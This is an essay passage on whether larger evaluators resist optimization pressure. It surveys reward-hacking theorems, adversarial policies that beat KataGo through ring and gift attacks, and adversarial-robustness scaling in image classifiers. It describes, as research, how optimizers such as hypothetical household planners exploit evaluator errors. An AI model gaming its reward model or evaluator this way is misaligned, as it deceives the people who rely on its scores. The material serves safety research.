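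Thin tails offer no guarantee if the errors depend on value. In another of their examples, value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator is exactly right about every plan worth less than −1 or more than 1. For the mediocre plans in between, its errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. About one plan in a billion deserves a score of 6 or more. But about one plan in a thousand is mediocre and gets such a score through a lucky error. Nearly all very high scores therefore go to mediocre plans, and true value stops improving. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, because the luckiest plans come from the upper edge of the mediocre group.)

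They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall under optimization even though reward models seem to have thin tails. A learned evaluator's errors surely depend on what is in the plan, so the reassuring figures in the table are a best case.

### Rare errors and guided search

Suppose an evaluator overrates one plan in a million by enough to place it above every plan it scores accurately. A planner that samples blindly has a 63% chance of finding such a plan in a million independent draws. If retraining makes these errors ten times rarer, that chance drops to 9.5%, and the planner needs ten million draws to get back to 63%. Each further tenfold reduction in the error rate again multiplies the number of draws needed by ten.

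Guided search can find a rare error in far fewer trials than random sampling if smaller errors lead up to it. Say the error requires twenty features, such as a new loan or a move to the coast, and that each occurs independently in half of all plans. About one plan in a million has all twenty. If each feature raises the score a little, a planner can start from any plan, change one feature at a time and keep the changes that raise the score, which takes about twenty trials. Requiring three more features would make the error eight times rarer but add only three trials. If the score doesn't change until all the features are in place, the planner must go back to sampling.

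Kwa and colleagues used guided search because sampling rarely finds extremes. Their algorithm changed short strings of tokens over a thousand rounds to raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score, which took about eight hours on one GPU. A language model would produce the best string about once in 10^582 attempts, yet that string scored only 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A planner that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in expected score, at the same KL divergence as choosing the best of 1.7 million samples. The search found no very large error even with an input this rare, though a stronger algorithm might find one.

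A high rate of agreement on a fixed set of plans can't exclude a disastrous error. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call a scoring function catastrophic if every optimizer, as its power grows without limit, drives human value to its minimum. They consider functions that disagree with human values on at most a fraction β of the possible states of the world. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic function exists whenever β is large enough to allow a mistake about a single state, meaning at least one divided by the number of states. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic function must get all of those wrong and at least one other, so a world with many perfect states tolerates more error.

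Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. An agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0. Cross and colleagues model an optimizer of power k by multiplying the probability of each setting by e^(kg), where g is the agent's score for that setting, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the four settings start out equally likely, the crash has a probability of 25% at k = 0, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50. With twenty switches there would be about a million settings, and a scoring function could be right about 99.9999% of them and still score a crash highest.

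In a continuous world, a catastrophic function provably exists however small β is. The proof constructs one by adding a narrow spike to the human value function at its lowest point, but it gives no estimate of how often training would produce a function like this.

### Goods that the score leaves out

An evaluator may also ignore a whole part of life, which distorts its scores for nearly every plan. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so at some point increasing one means reducing another. The score counts only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the optimizer could reduce an uncounted attribute further, use the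 freed resources to increase a counted one, and raise the score.

They illustrate this with a recommendation system. Ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being matter equally, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, they start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, and the system optimizes only revenue and engagement. The four values initially total 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement together and lowers the other two equally, the total rises to 20 when all four reach 5. But revenue and engagement can still increase, so the system continues until each is about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

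Their main theorem gives a condition, compactness, under which the loss can be as large as one likes. Roughly, compactness means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state stays feasible and its true value stays above a given level. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a loss is guaranteed only if some uncounted attribute can fall low enough. In Neth's example, true value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. Optimizing happiness alone ends with a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each but a slight gain for one that started with 2 of each. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although optimization can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad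 life can get.

Neth replaces it with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute the score leaves out is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimizing the score eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The condition seems plausible for friendship, since few families would give up all their friends for any salary. Like the original theorems, this result concerns the long run and does not show when the decline begins.

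It is debatable how well this describes a learned evaluator. A language model's score can respond to anything in the account of a year, so a larger model may well detect loneliness that a smaller one missed. But size doesn't help with things that the simulator never writes down or that the human raters consistently ignored.

Counting every attribute doesn't guarantee a good result either. Cross and colleagues consider scores that rise with every attribute but weight them differently than people do. They prove that the worst of these scores can lead the optimizer to the worst of the efficient states, those in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Less extreme errors in the weights do much less harm. If happiness and beauty matter equally and their squares have a fixed sum, optimizing a score that gives happiness double weight still achieves 95% of the best possible total, and giving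 it ten times the weight achieves 77%. Here a more accurate evaluator brings steady gains, much as it does with normally distributed errors.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can reach the best state by repeatedly changing which attributes the score counts, provided that the uncounted ones stay fixed in the meantime. Neth objects that this requires knowing how much each attribute matters in each state, and people use a simplified score because they can't measure that. Neth finds a weaker version more practical, in which people stop optimizing when life seems to be getting worse and then look for a better score. This requires knowing only whether life is getting better or worse, though with household plans people may find that out a year late.

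### Scores that never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a score unhackable if no change that raises it ever lowers true value. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the clean rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, a score that gives one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same score is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns two points for a value of 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen earns one point for a value of 3.

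A robot that can choose at random among its actions has a continuous range of behavior. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for such a robot, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all behavior exactly as true value does or gives everything the same score. In the proof, the value of any behavior is a weighted sum, where each weight is how often the robot takes a particular action in a particular state. We can therefore picture the score and the true value as two arrows in a space with many dimensions. Unless the arrows point the same way, moving in some direction raises the score and lowers the true value. A robot that can adjust its behavior slightly in every direction can make that move. Confining the robot to behavior that already scores well doesn't help, because small adjustments remain possible.

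An earlier theorem holds that some useful unhackable score always exists for a finite list of behaviors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to that theorem and extends the impossibility result to simulators. If a simulator's ranking of behaviors differs at all from the true ranking, then on a rich enough set of behaviors it puts some pair in the wrong order. The household planner relies on a simulator to write its accounts, so it could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes even if the evaluator made none.

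These theorems do little to settle whether scaling helps, because they treat a tiny misranking the same as a disastrous one. An evaluator is hackable whether it misranks two almost equally good years or scores a crash above a good year. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable score may not lead to hacking in practice. The definition also counts cases where very good behavior gets a low score, even when training is unlikely to produce that behavior, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes.

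In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make a much weaker assumption, that the score correlates with true value on the behavior of a base policy, such as the original planner before training. They prove that optimization then improves true value if the new planner stays close enough to the original, and that a stronger correlation lets it move further. They measure the distance by χ² divergence, which is the squared ratio of each output's new probability to its original probability, averaged over the original planner's outputs, minus 1.

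If score and true value V are measured in standard deviations and have a positive correlation r, the score equals rV plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with V and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a planner at χ² divergence D can shift the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²)D). If the average score rises by g, average true value must therefore rise by at least (g − √((1 − r²)D))/r.

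For best-of-n, D is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or about n/2. The table's better evaluator has a correlation of 0.89 with true value. If its scores are normally distributed, this bound guarantees a gain of about 0.69 standard deviations for ten candidates, almost nothing for fifty and nothing for a hundred. To guarantee any gain, the correlation would have to exceed 0.989 for a thousand candidates and about 0.99998 for a million.

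With normal errors, the household still gains. The bound is much more pessimistic because it allows any errors consistent with the correlation, including errors concentrated on the highest-scoring plans. A developer who knows only that an evaluator correlates well with human judgment on ordinary plans can't tell which kind of errors it makes. In each of the four realistic settings Laidlaw and colleagues studied, including traffic control and blood-glucose regulation, the correlation broke down under unrestrained optimization and true value fell below that of the base policy.

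### Size and smoothness

A theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) relates a model's size to how smoothly it can fit its training data. A smooth evaluator changes its score only a little when the input changes a little, and its Lipschitz constant is the steepest change in score per unit of distance. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples, each described by d numbers, so closely that it fits some of the noise too. Under certain conditions on the data and the model, its Lipschitz constant must be at least roughly √(nd/p). For 100,000 examples of 1,000 numbers each, a model with 100,000 parameters has a constant of at least about 32, and lowering that minimum to about 1 takes 100 million parameters.

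A model that is too small therefore has to be jagged somewhere, which means that small changes to an input can produce large changes in its score. This is a reason to want large evaluators, but the law only sets a minimum size, and a large model can still be jagged. Smoothness also doesn't make the scores right, since an evaluator that gave every plan the same score would be perfectly smooth. It limits the error only on plans close to those the evaluator already judges correctly, and a planner may choose plans far from them.

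Computing power can matter as well as size. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if certain cryptographic puzzles are as hard as cryptographers assume, some models accept harmful inputs that no filter with much less computing power than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

### What a larger evaluator would have to change

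If no score is off by more than ε, the highest-scoring plan is at most 2ε worse than the best plan available. The best plan's score is at least its value minus ε, so the highest score is at least that much too, and the value of the plan with that score is at most ε below it. This holds for any number of candidates and any search method. Scaling the evaluator would be enough if it steadily reduced the largest error on any plan the planner could produce. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases a score can be arbitrarily far from true value in some states.

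If the evaluator's errors have no limit, the outcome depends on what share of high-scoring plans deserve their scores. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is excellent and one in a million is bad but gets the same score. A random choice among the top scorers is then bad about 1% of the time, and drawing more candidates doesn't change that. If a larger evaluator makes the error ten times rarer, this falls to about 0.1%.

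That calculation requires the bad plans to score no higher than the excellent ones. If errors can inflate the bad plans' scores without limit, or even put them slightly ahead, a long enough search will pick bad plans every time. It also requires blind sampling, because a planner trained by reinforcement learning will drift towards whichever group is easier to reach from where it starts. Whether a larger evaluator makes the error rarer depends on the error's source. More parameters and examples can correct a mistaken belief about life by the sea, unless the raters share it.

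## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

The calculations above assume a pattern of errors, because nobody knows what errors a very good wellbeing evaluator would make. In the board game Go, researchers can study an evaluator that already judges positions better than people do. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the top professionals, by four games to one (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). KataGo, a later open-source program, is much stronger than AlphaGo, but researchers have trained opponents that beat KataGo most of the time even though they lose to beginners.

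### How KataGo judges a position

KataGo combines a neural network with a search over moves. For any position, the network estimates the chance of winning and how promising each legal move is. The search follows a line of moves to a position it has not yet examined, runs the network there, and averages the result into the estimates for the moves that led to it. Each pass through this process is called a visit. Later visits concentrate on moves with good averages, but some go to promising moves that the search has neglected. KataGo generally plays the move with the most visits. Increasing the number of visits therefore gives the evaluator more computation without changing the network.

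In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) set out to beat KataGo's strongest well-tested network of mid-2022. They estimated that it played like a weak professional without search, was superhuman above 128 visits per move, and was far beyond the best human players at 4,096.

The researchers froze KataGo so that it could not learn from its losses, then trained a new program by having it play the frozen copy repeatedly. The new program learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, so it needed to be able to run that network on any position, but not to read its parameters. The new program started from random parameters and played early, weak versions of KataGo before later ones. Its own network was also much smaller, using about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's.

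### An attack that a little search defeats

The first version of the paper, from November 2022, described an attack on KataGo's network playing without search. The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo has surrounded nearly everything. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules, KataGo gets no points for areas that still contain enemy stones. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training it took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, when it was one move from losing by about 86.

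Some people objected that KataGo had only learned human habits, since human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them. Wang and colleagues replied that they had turned off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it had trained on.

A better reason not to worry about this attack is that it fails when KataGo searches enough. With just 8 visits per move, the adversary won only 15% of games. An adversary that simulated both KataGo's network and its search won 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and the attack no longer worked at 32 visits or more. The researchers also barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But this rule created a new weakness. In some positions whoever plays next loses stones, so it is better to pass, and another adversary learned to steer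 the game into those positions.

### An attack that search does not defeat

Wang and colleagues repeated the training with the passing rule in place and got an adversary that plays quite differently. It places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which even someone who has played Go for only a few months might see. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

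David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts a group's neighbouring empty points by passing information along its stones. In a ring, the information would circulate, so the network would count the same points repeatedly and the group would look very safe. The researchers found some support for this when they broke the ring by swapping the colour of a single stone. The swap barely affected the state of the game but dramatically changed the evaluation. Rings are rare in normal play, which may be why KataGo never corrected the error over millions of games against itself.

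This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searched, the attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The 95.7% win rate sometimes given for the same attack, at 4,096 visits, is against KataGo with the passing rule switched on. One appendix gives 76.7% at ten million visits, which can't come from the same 50 games. The difference between that and 72% hardly matters, because 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Results also changed in the third version of the paper, which replaced the original cyclic adversary with one trained against more search.

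Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, against at least 15,881 for KataGo, which gives the paper's figure of just under 14%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later raised the estimate for KataGo to 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to about 10%. The increase was partly because KataGo's self-play had used more search than the first estimate allowed for. A little over halfway through its training, the adversary already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

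### What longer thinking bought

When KataGo's search increased from 4,096 to ten million visits per move, about 2,400 times as much computation, its win rate rose from 3% to 28%. To see what the extra search was doing, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier cyclic adversary with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

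Longer search corrected many errors, but the adversary could adapt to it. The later version, trained against KataGo using up to 131,072 visits, set its traps further ahead. In games against the earlier version, KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. Against the later version, with KataGo using ten million visits, it came an average of 8.4 moves before. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits for each. It still chose a losing move every time.

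The adversary was not winning by out-thinking KataGo. It used 600 visits per move throughout, and giving it more did not help.

### Beginners, experts and other programs

The cyclic adversary plays Go poorly and beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. A Go novice who co-wrote the paper beat the adversary in both reported games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public Go server, the adversary played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which put it at some disadvantage, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have changed much.

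Other programs have the same blind spot. With no further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both playing at superhuman strength. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat those programs. Wang and colleagues also describe a separate study in which Timbers and colleagues trained a similar attack against a private copy of AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, and won 65% of games when the copy used 800 visits.

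People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied the adversary's games, then played without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on the server at the time. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. He won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several top programs. An attacker could therefore develop an exploit on an open model and use it on a closed one after seeing very few of the closed model's decisions.

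### Three attempts at a defence

None of these programs had been built to resist attack, so it was possible that a modest effort would fix them. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: practice on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. They then trained new adversaries against each finished defender. An attacker who uses as much compute as the defender can always train an equally good player and win half the games, so an attack is interesting mainly when it uses much less. The compute figures in the table include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

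| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
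| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the next attack round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the next attack round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from another separate adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
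| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The paper's introduction quotes win rates of 92% and 90% for attacks on the first two defences, but doesn't say there how much search the defender used.)

In December 2022, David Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions containing rings, many of which he had spent hours editing by hand. By May 2023, this training let KataGo beat the original adversary in all 400 test games at 1,600 visits and in 94% of games without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. It improved more slowly than it had against the undefended network, and Wang and colleagues guessed that reaching a 90% win rate might take about 10,000 GPU-days.

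Tseng and colleagues attacked a KataGo network from December 2023, which had done about three times as much of this training. One of their adversaries learned a new "gift attack", which sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that had looked dead survives. KataGo's network receives the illegal moves as part of its input, so this information was available to it. The gift attack quickly becomes less effective above about 1,000 visits. A second adversary used rings again and still won 27% of games at 65,536 visits.

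Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained the 2023 adversary against the May network for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo by then. The adversary learned to build a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Pelrine successfully copied this version on his third try, against the December network.

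For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. During its training rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its general skill. The final version was still superhuman, though it lost about two-thirds of its games against the undefended network.

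With 256 visits, each defender learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had practised on, and with modest search it usually beat the earlier adversaries too. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days in total, about an eighteenth of the 5,114 used for the attacks. But after the last round, the researchers trained the adversary once more, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

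They also trained two separate adversaries that had never seen the intermediate defenders. Both did well at 512 visits, but at 4,096 they won only 4% and 5% of games. The undefended network had lost 97% at that level, so the nine rounds helped, though it is hard to say how much. Training an adversary can stall for hundreds of GPU-days and then suddenly produce a strong attack, as happened with the original cyclic adversary, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the defender is safe.

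KataGo and the other vulnerable programs mostly use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. That could explain why they misjudge a large ring. For the third defence, the researchers trained a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players.

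The original adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without having trained against it. With further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the table mostly reflects how little training the transformer had received. The extra training for the attack took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. In one test on a small board, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a position that White was losing. Moving one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 1.7%. Convolution therefore isn't the cause of the weakness, and the researchers now suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents that share its mistakes.

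They also tested copies of the transformer saved during training and found that it became more vulnerable to the original attack as it became stronger. A small convolutional network trained for comparison showed the same pattern. This is the most direct evidence from Go against the hope that programs become more robust as they become more skilled, although it concerns one kind of attack and two fairly small training runs.

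### One mistake or many

To a human player, nearly all these attacks are the same. Someone who knows how to beat one ring attack can almost certainly beat the others, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring. Wu made a similar point in a comment on *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the experiments. He classed both the attack on the transformer and one of the later, stranger-looking attacks as ring attacks, and thought the particular variant an adversary happens to find should be given little weight.

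KataGo trained on a great many examples of rings over more than a year and still didn't learn the general rule well enough, though a beginner can learn it from a short explanation. It became good at the rings in its training but stayed weak on rings of other shapes and sizes, even though its errors on rings seem to share one cause that retraining ought to be able to remove. A wellbeing evaluator retrained on overrated moves to the seaside could likewise go on overrating moves to a lake.

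### KataGo since 2024

The newest KataGo network with published attack results dates from May 2024. That month the project also began releasing a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues left out because their attack software would have needed more engineering work. KataGo was still improving in 2026, according to its release notes, but nobody seems to have published a test of the ring or gift attacks on its networks from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the weakness has shrunk.

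In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start (technews, 2026, *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか*). In the deciding game he secured territory early and avoided most big fights, so his win is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength rather than its worst-case robustness. Pelrine had beaten an older KataGo bot while giving it nine stones. The gap between those two handicaps gives a fair idea of how far worst-case robustness can lag behind average skill.

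### From Go to household plans

It should be easy to build a robust evaluator for Go. Dean notes that the game's rules are deterministic and that the only reward is a win or a loss at the end. The choice of moves is limited, and a better answer to an attack never conflicts with good play. Every successful attack is also easy to detect, because KataGo loses the game. That helps explain why repairs took so little effort in the nine rounds, since the result of each game labelled the training examples automatically. The household planner's company gets no such signal when its evaluator overrates a plan.

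Search is also easier in Go than in judging wellbeing. When KataGo looks twenty moves ahead, it knows exactly what board those moves would produce, and only its judgment of that final position can be wrong. An evaluator that thinks longer about a family's move to another city has to guess what happens next, and its guesses may contain the same mistakes as its first impression. The Go results therefore probably overstate how much extra thinking can help a wellbeing evaluator.

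In other respects the experiments favoured the attacker. The adversary could play unlimited games against a frozen KataGo, and could run KataGo's network even in the middle of a game. Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model gives the planner almost as much access, but the target would keep changing if the developer kept retraining the evaluator. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence of this kind, in which the defender updates during an attack, but they didn't test it.

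The adversary also differed from a planner in that it could win only by making KataGo fail. A planner can raise its score with good plans too, and one that starts out competent may find those first. There is a little evidence for this. When the researchers started an adversary from a copy of KataGo instead of from a weak or random player, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which time other adversaries had clearly improved. They stopped there, so it might have found an exploit with more training.

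Greater strength can remove exploitable errors if it brings play close enough to perfect. On boards of 8 by 8 points, where Wu considers the game tentatively solved, neither the ring attacks nor the gift attack worked. They began to succeed on boards of about 11 by 11 and larger. A full-size board has around 10^172 possible positions, and KataGo can be superhuman there and still far from perfect. There are far more possible household plans, so a wellbeing evaluator could be better than any human judge and have even more room for error than KataGo has.

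The Go studies show that high average strength doesn't guarantee worst-case robustness, even with a great deal of search, but they don't show that a robust Go program is impossible. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work if finding each attack took much less compute. They also point to methods that train against a varied population of opponents, and to DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego with a method designed to approach unexploitable play. Nobody has yet reported trying either approach on a Go program as strong as KataGo.

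## Image and text classifiers: what size and training buy

Most of the Go experiments attacked one strong program at a time, so they provide little evidence about how robustness changes as an evaluator grows. Classifiers are evaluators that sort inputs into categories, for example by labelling a photo "horse" or an email "spam". They are better for studying the effect of size because researchers know the right answers in advance and can train hundreds of them that differ mainly in size.

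### Small changes to small images

The longest record comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The best classifiers label nearly all of them correctly. In the standard robustness test, an automated search can change each pixel's red, green and blue values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. People rarely notice the change, but before 2024 no classifier on the main public leaderboard labeled much more than 71% of the altered photos correctly.

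Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether more computing power would close the gap. They used adversarial training, in which a ten-step search alters each image before the network learns from it. This makes every training step about nine times as expensive. Their networks had between 6 million and 316 million parameters and learned from 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The researchers then fitted a formula to the results:

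L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the network's loss, a measure of its error on both ordinary and altered images. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grows, but E stays the same however large both become. With good synthetic images, the best approach under the formula is to increase N and D at about the same rate. For a hundred times as much compute, that means a network about nine times as large and about eleven times as many images.

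This showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of that size scored one point higher with the same training compute. With more compute, the researchers reached 73.71%, a new record by almost three points.

According to the forecast, further scaling would raise accuracy on altered photos slowly until it leveled off near 90%, which was also the estimate for people. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network's training, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. A forecast so far beyond the data is only rough, and better training methods could reduce the computation needed, but it is a strong argument against relying on size and data alone.

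People would get only about 90% partly because some alterations destroyed the evidence for the original label. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered photos that had fooled the record network and recognized about 64% of them on average. If they would also have recognized every photo the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the photos invalid, meaning that the evidence for the original label was gone. In 39% of these, the picture now plainly showed something else, and the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

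Leaving out the invalid photos raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The invalid photos therefore explain part of the apparent failure, but a 17-point gap remains. The comparison favors people, because the search targeted only the network's weaknesses.

The invalid photos matter for wellbeing evaluators too. A robustness test assumes that the attack changes the score but not the correct answer. Anyone can check this for a photo of a horse by looking at it. But when a planner rewrites a plan to raise its score, it may also change how good the year would be. Researchers would then need to know the plan's true value to tell an exploit from an improvement.

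Larger networks have since done well on ImageNet, a harder collection of full-size photos in a thousand categories. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 classifier with about a billion parameters, which its developers trained adversarially on some five billion examples. It labelled 71% of altered ImageNet photos correctly, over ten points better than earlier work. The search could change each pixel value only half as much as in the CIFAR-10 test, so the two figures of 71% aren't comparable. Even so, the result shows that large-scale adversarial training was still improving robustness.

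### Larger models under fixed tests

Other studies report a much more favorable relation between size and robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models from different developers, with training sets of between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Averaged over six kinds of test, the attack success rate in percent fell with model size as 141.18 − 13.39 log10(N), where N is the number of parameters. That gives about 42% for a model with 25 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. The line would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, so it must flatten before that.

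Models trained on more images also had lower attack success rates, by about three points for each tenfold increase, but the larger models had usually been trained on more images. When the researchers separated the two effects, size accounted for 12.5 points per tenfold increase and data for only half a point. The quality of the data seemed to matter more than the amount. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an average attack success rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than the rates for models trained on about 155 times as many.

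These results are weaker evidence than the word "attack" suggests, because none of the six tests was adaptive. An adaptive attack observes how a model responds and adjusts the input until the model fails. Here the researchers applied the same kinds of alteration to every model:

- random shifts in color, contrast or brightness
- two families of semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the photo
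- objects cut out and pasted onto artificial backgrounds
- ordinary corruption such as blur, noise and bad weather
- paintings, sketches and embroidery of the same kinds of object

This shows how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs, which is useful to know about an evaluator, but nobody searched for the inputs it gets most wrong. Zimmerli and colleagues call for tests with gradient-based attacks, which use the model's internal calculations to find such inputs.

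In their detailed figures, one large model had an overall attack success rate of 18.5%, but the rate varied widely by type of alteration. Changes in color saturation fooled the model only 2.3% of the time, while a dense pattern of circles fooled it 69.8% of the time. Even an optimizer limited to these two dozen alterations could choose the most effective one and succeed much more often than the overall rate suggests.

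The researchers also retrained a small network on photos covered with geometric patterns. It learned to handle patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not the same patterns in new colors. Six people who took a similar test scored above 93% at every level of difficulty. Training KataGo on rings had a similarly narrow effect.

### Images optimized against a classifier

Tests that allow only slight changes to a real photo differ greatly from a planner's situation. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) removed this limit by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until a classifier was more than 90% confident that the image showed, say, a cat. If the classifier represented cats accurately, the resulting image should look like a cat.

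Images optimized against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still look like noise, and so do images optimized against CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture fits a written description. Real photos usually score about 0.3 against a simple description, and pure noise scores about 0.25. Optimization reached 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom" without producing anything like a bedroom. It reached the same score just as easily when the description was a string of random letters. CLIP therefore ranks ordinary photos sensibly but gives its highest scores to images that look like noise.

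Adversarial training makes the images found by the search more recognizable, but only for some categories. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The search produced nothing recognizable from a network with 43% accuracy on altered photos, recognizable dogs and horses from one with 60%, and recognizable dogs, horses and deer from one with 71%. For most other categories, even the most robust networks yielded images that looked like noise.

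The 90% threshold makes this a demanding test, because robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident about real photos. The search had to reach scores higher than real photos normally get, but a planner that trains for the highest possible score will do the same.

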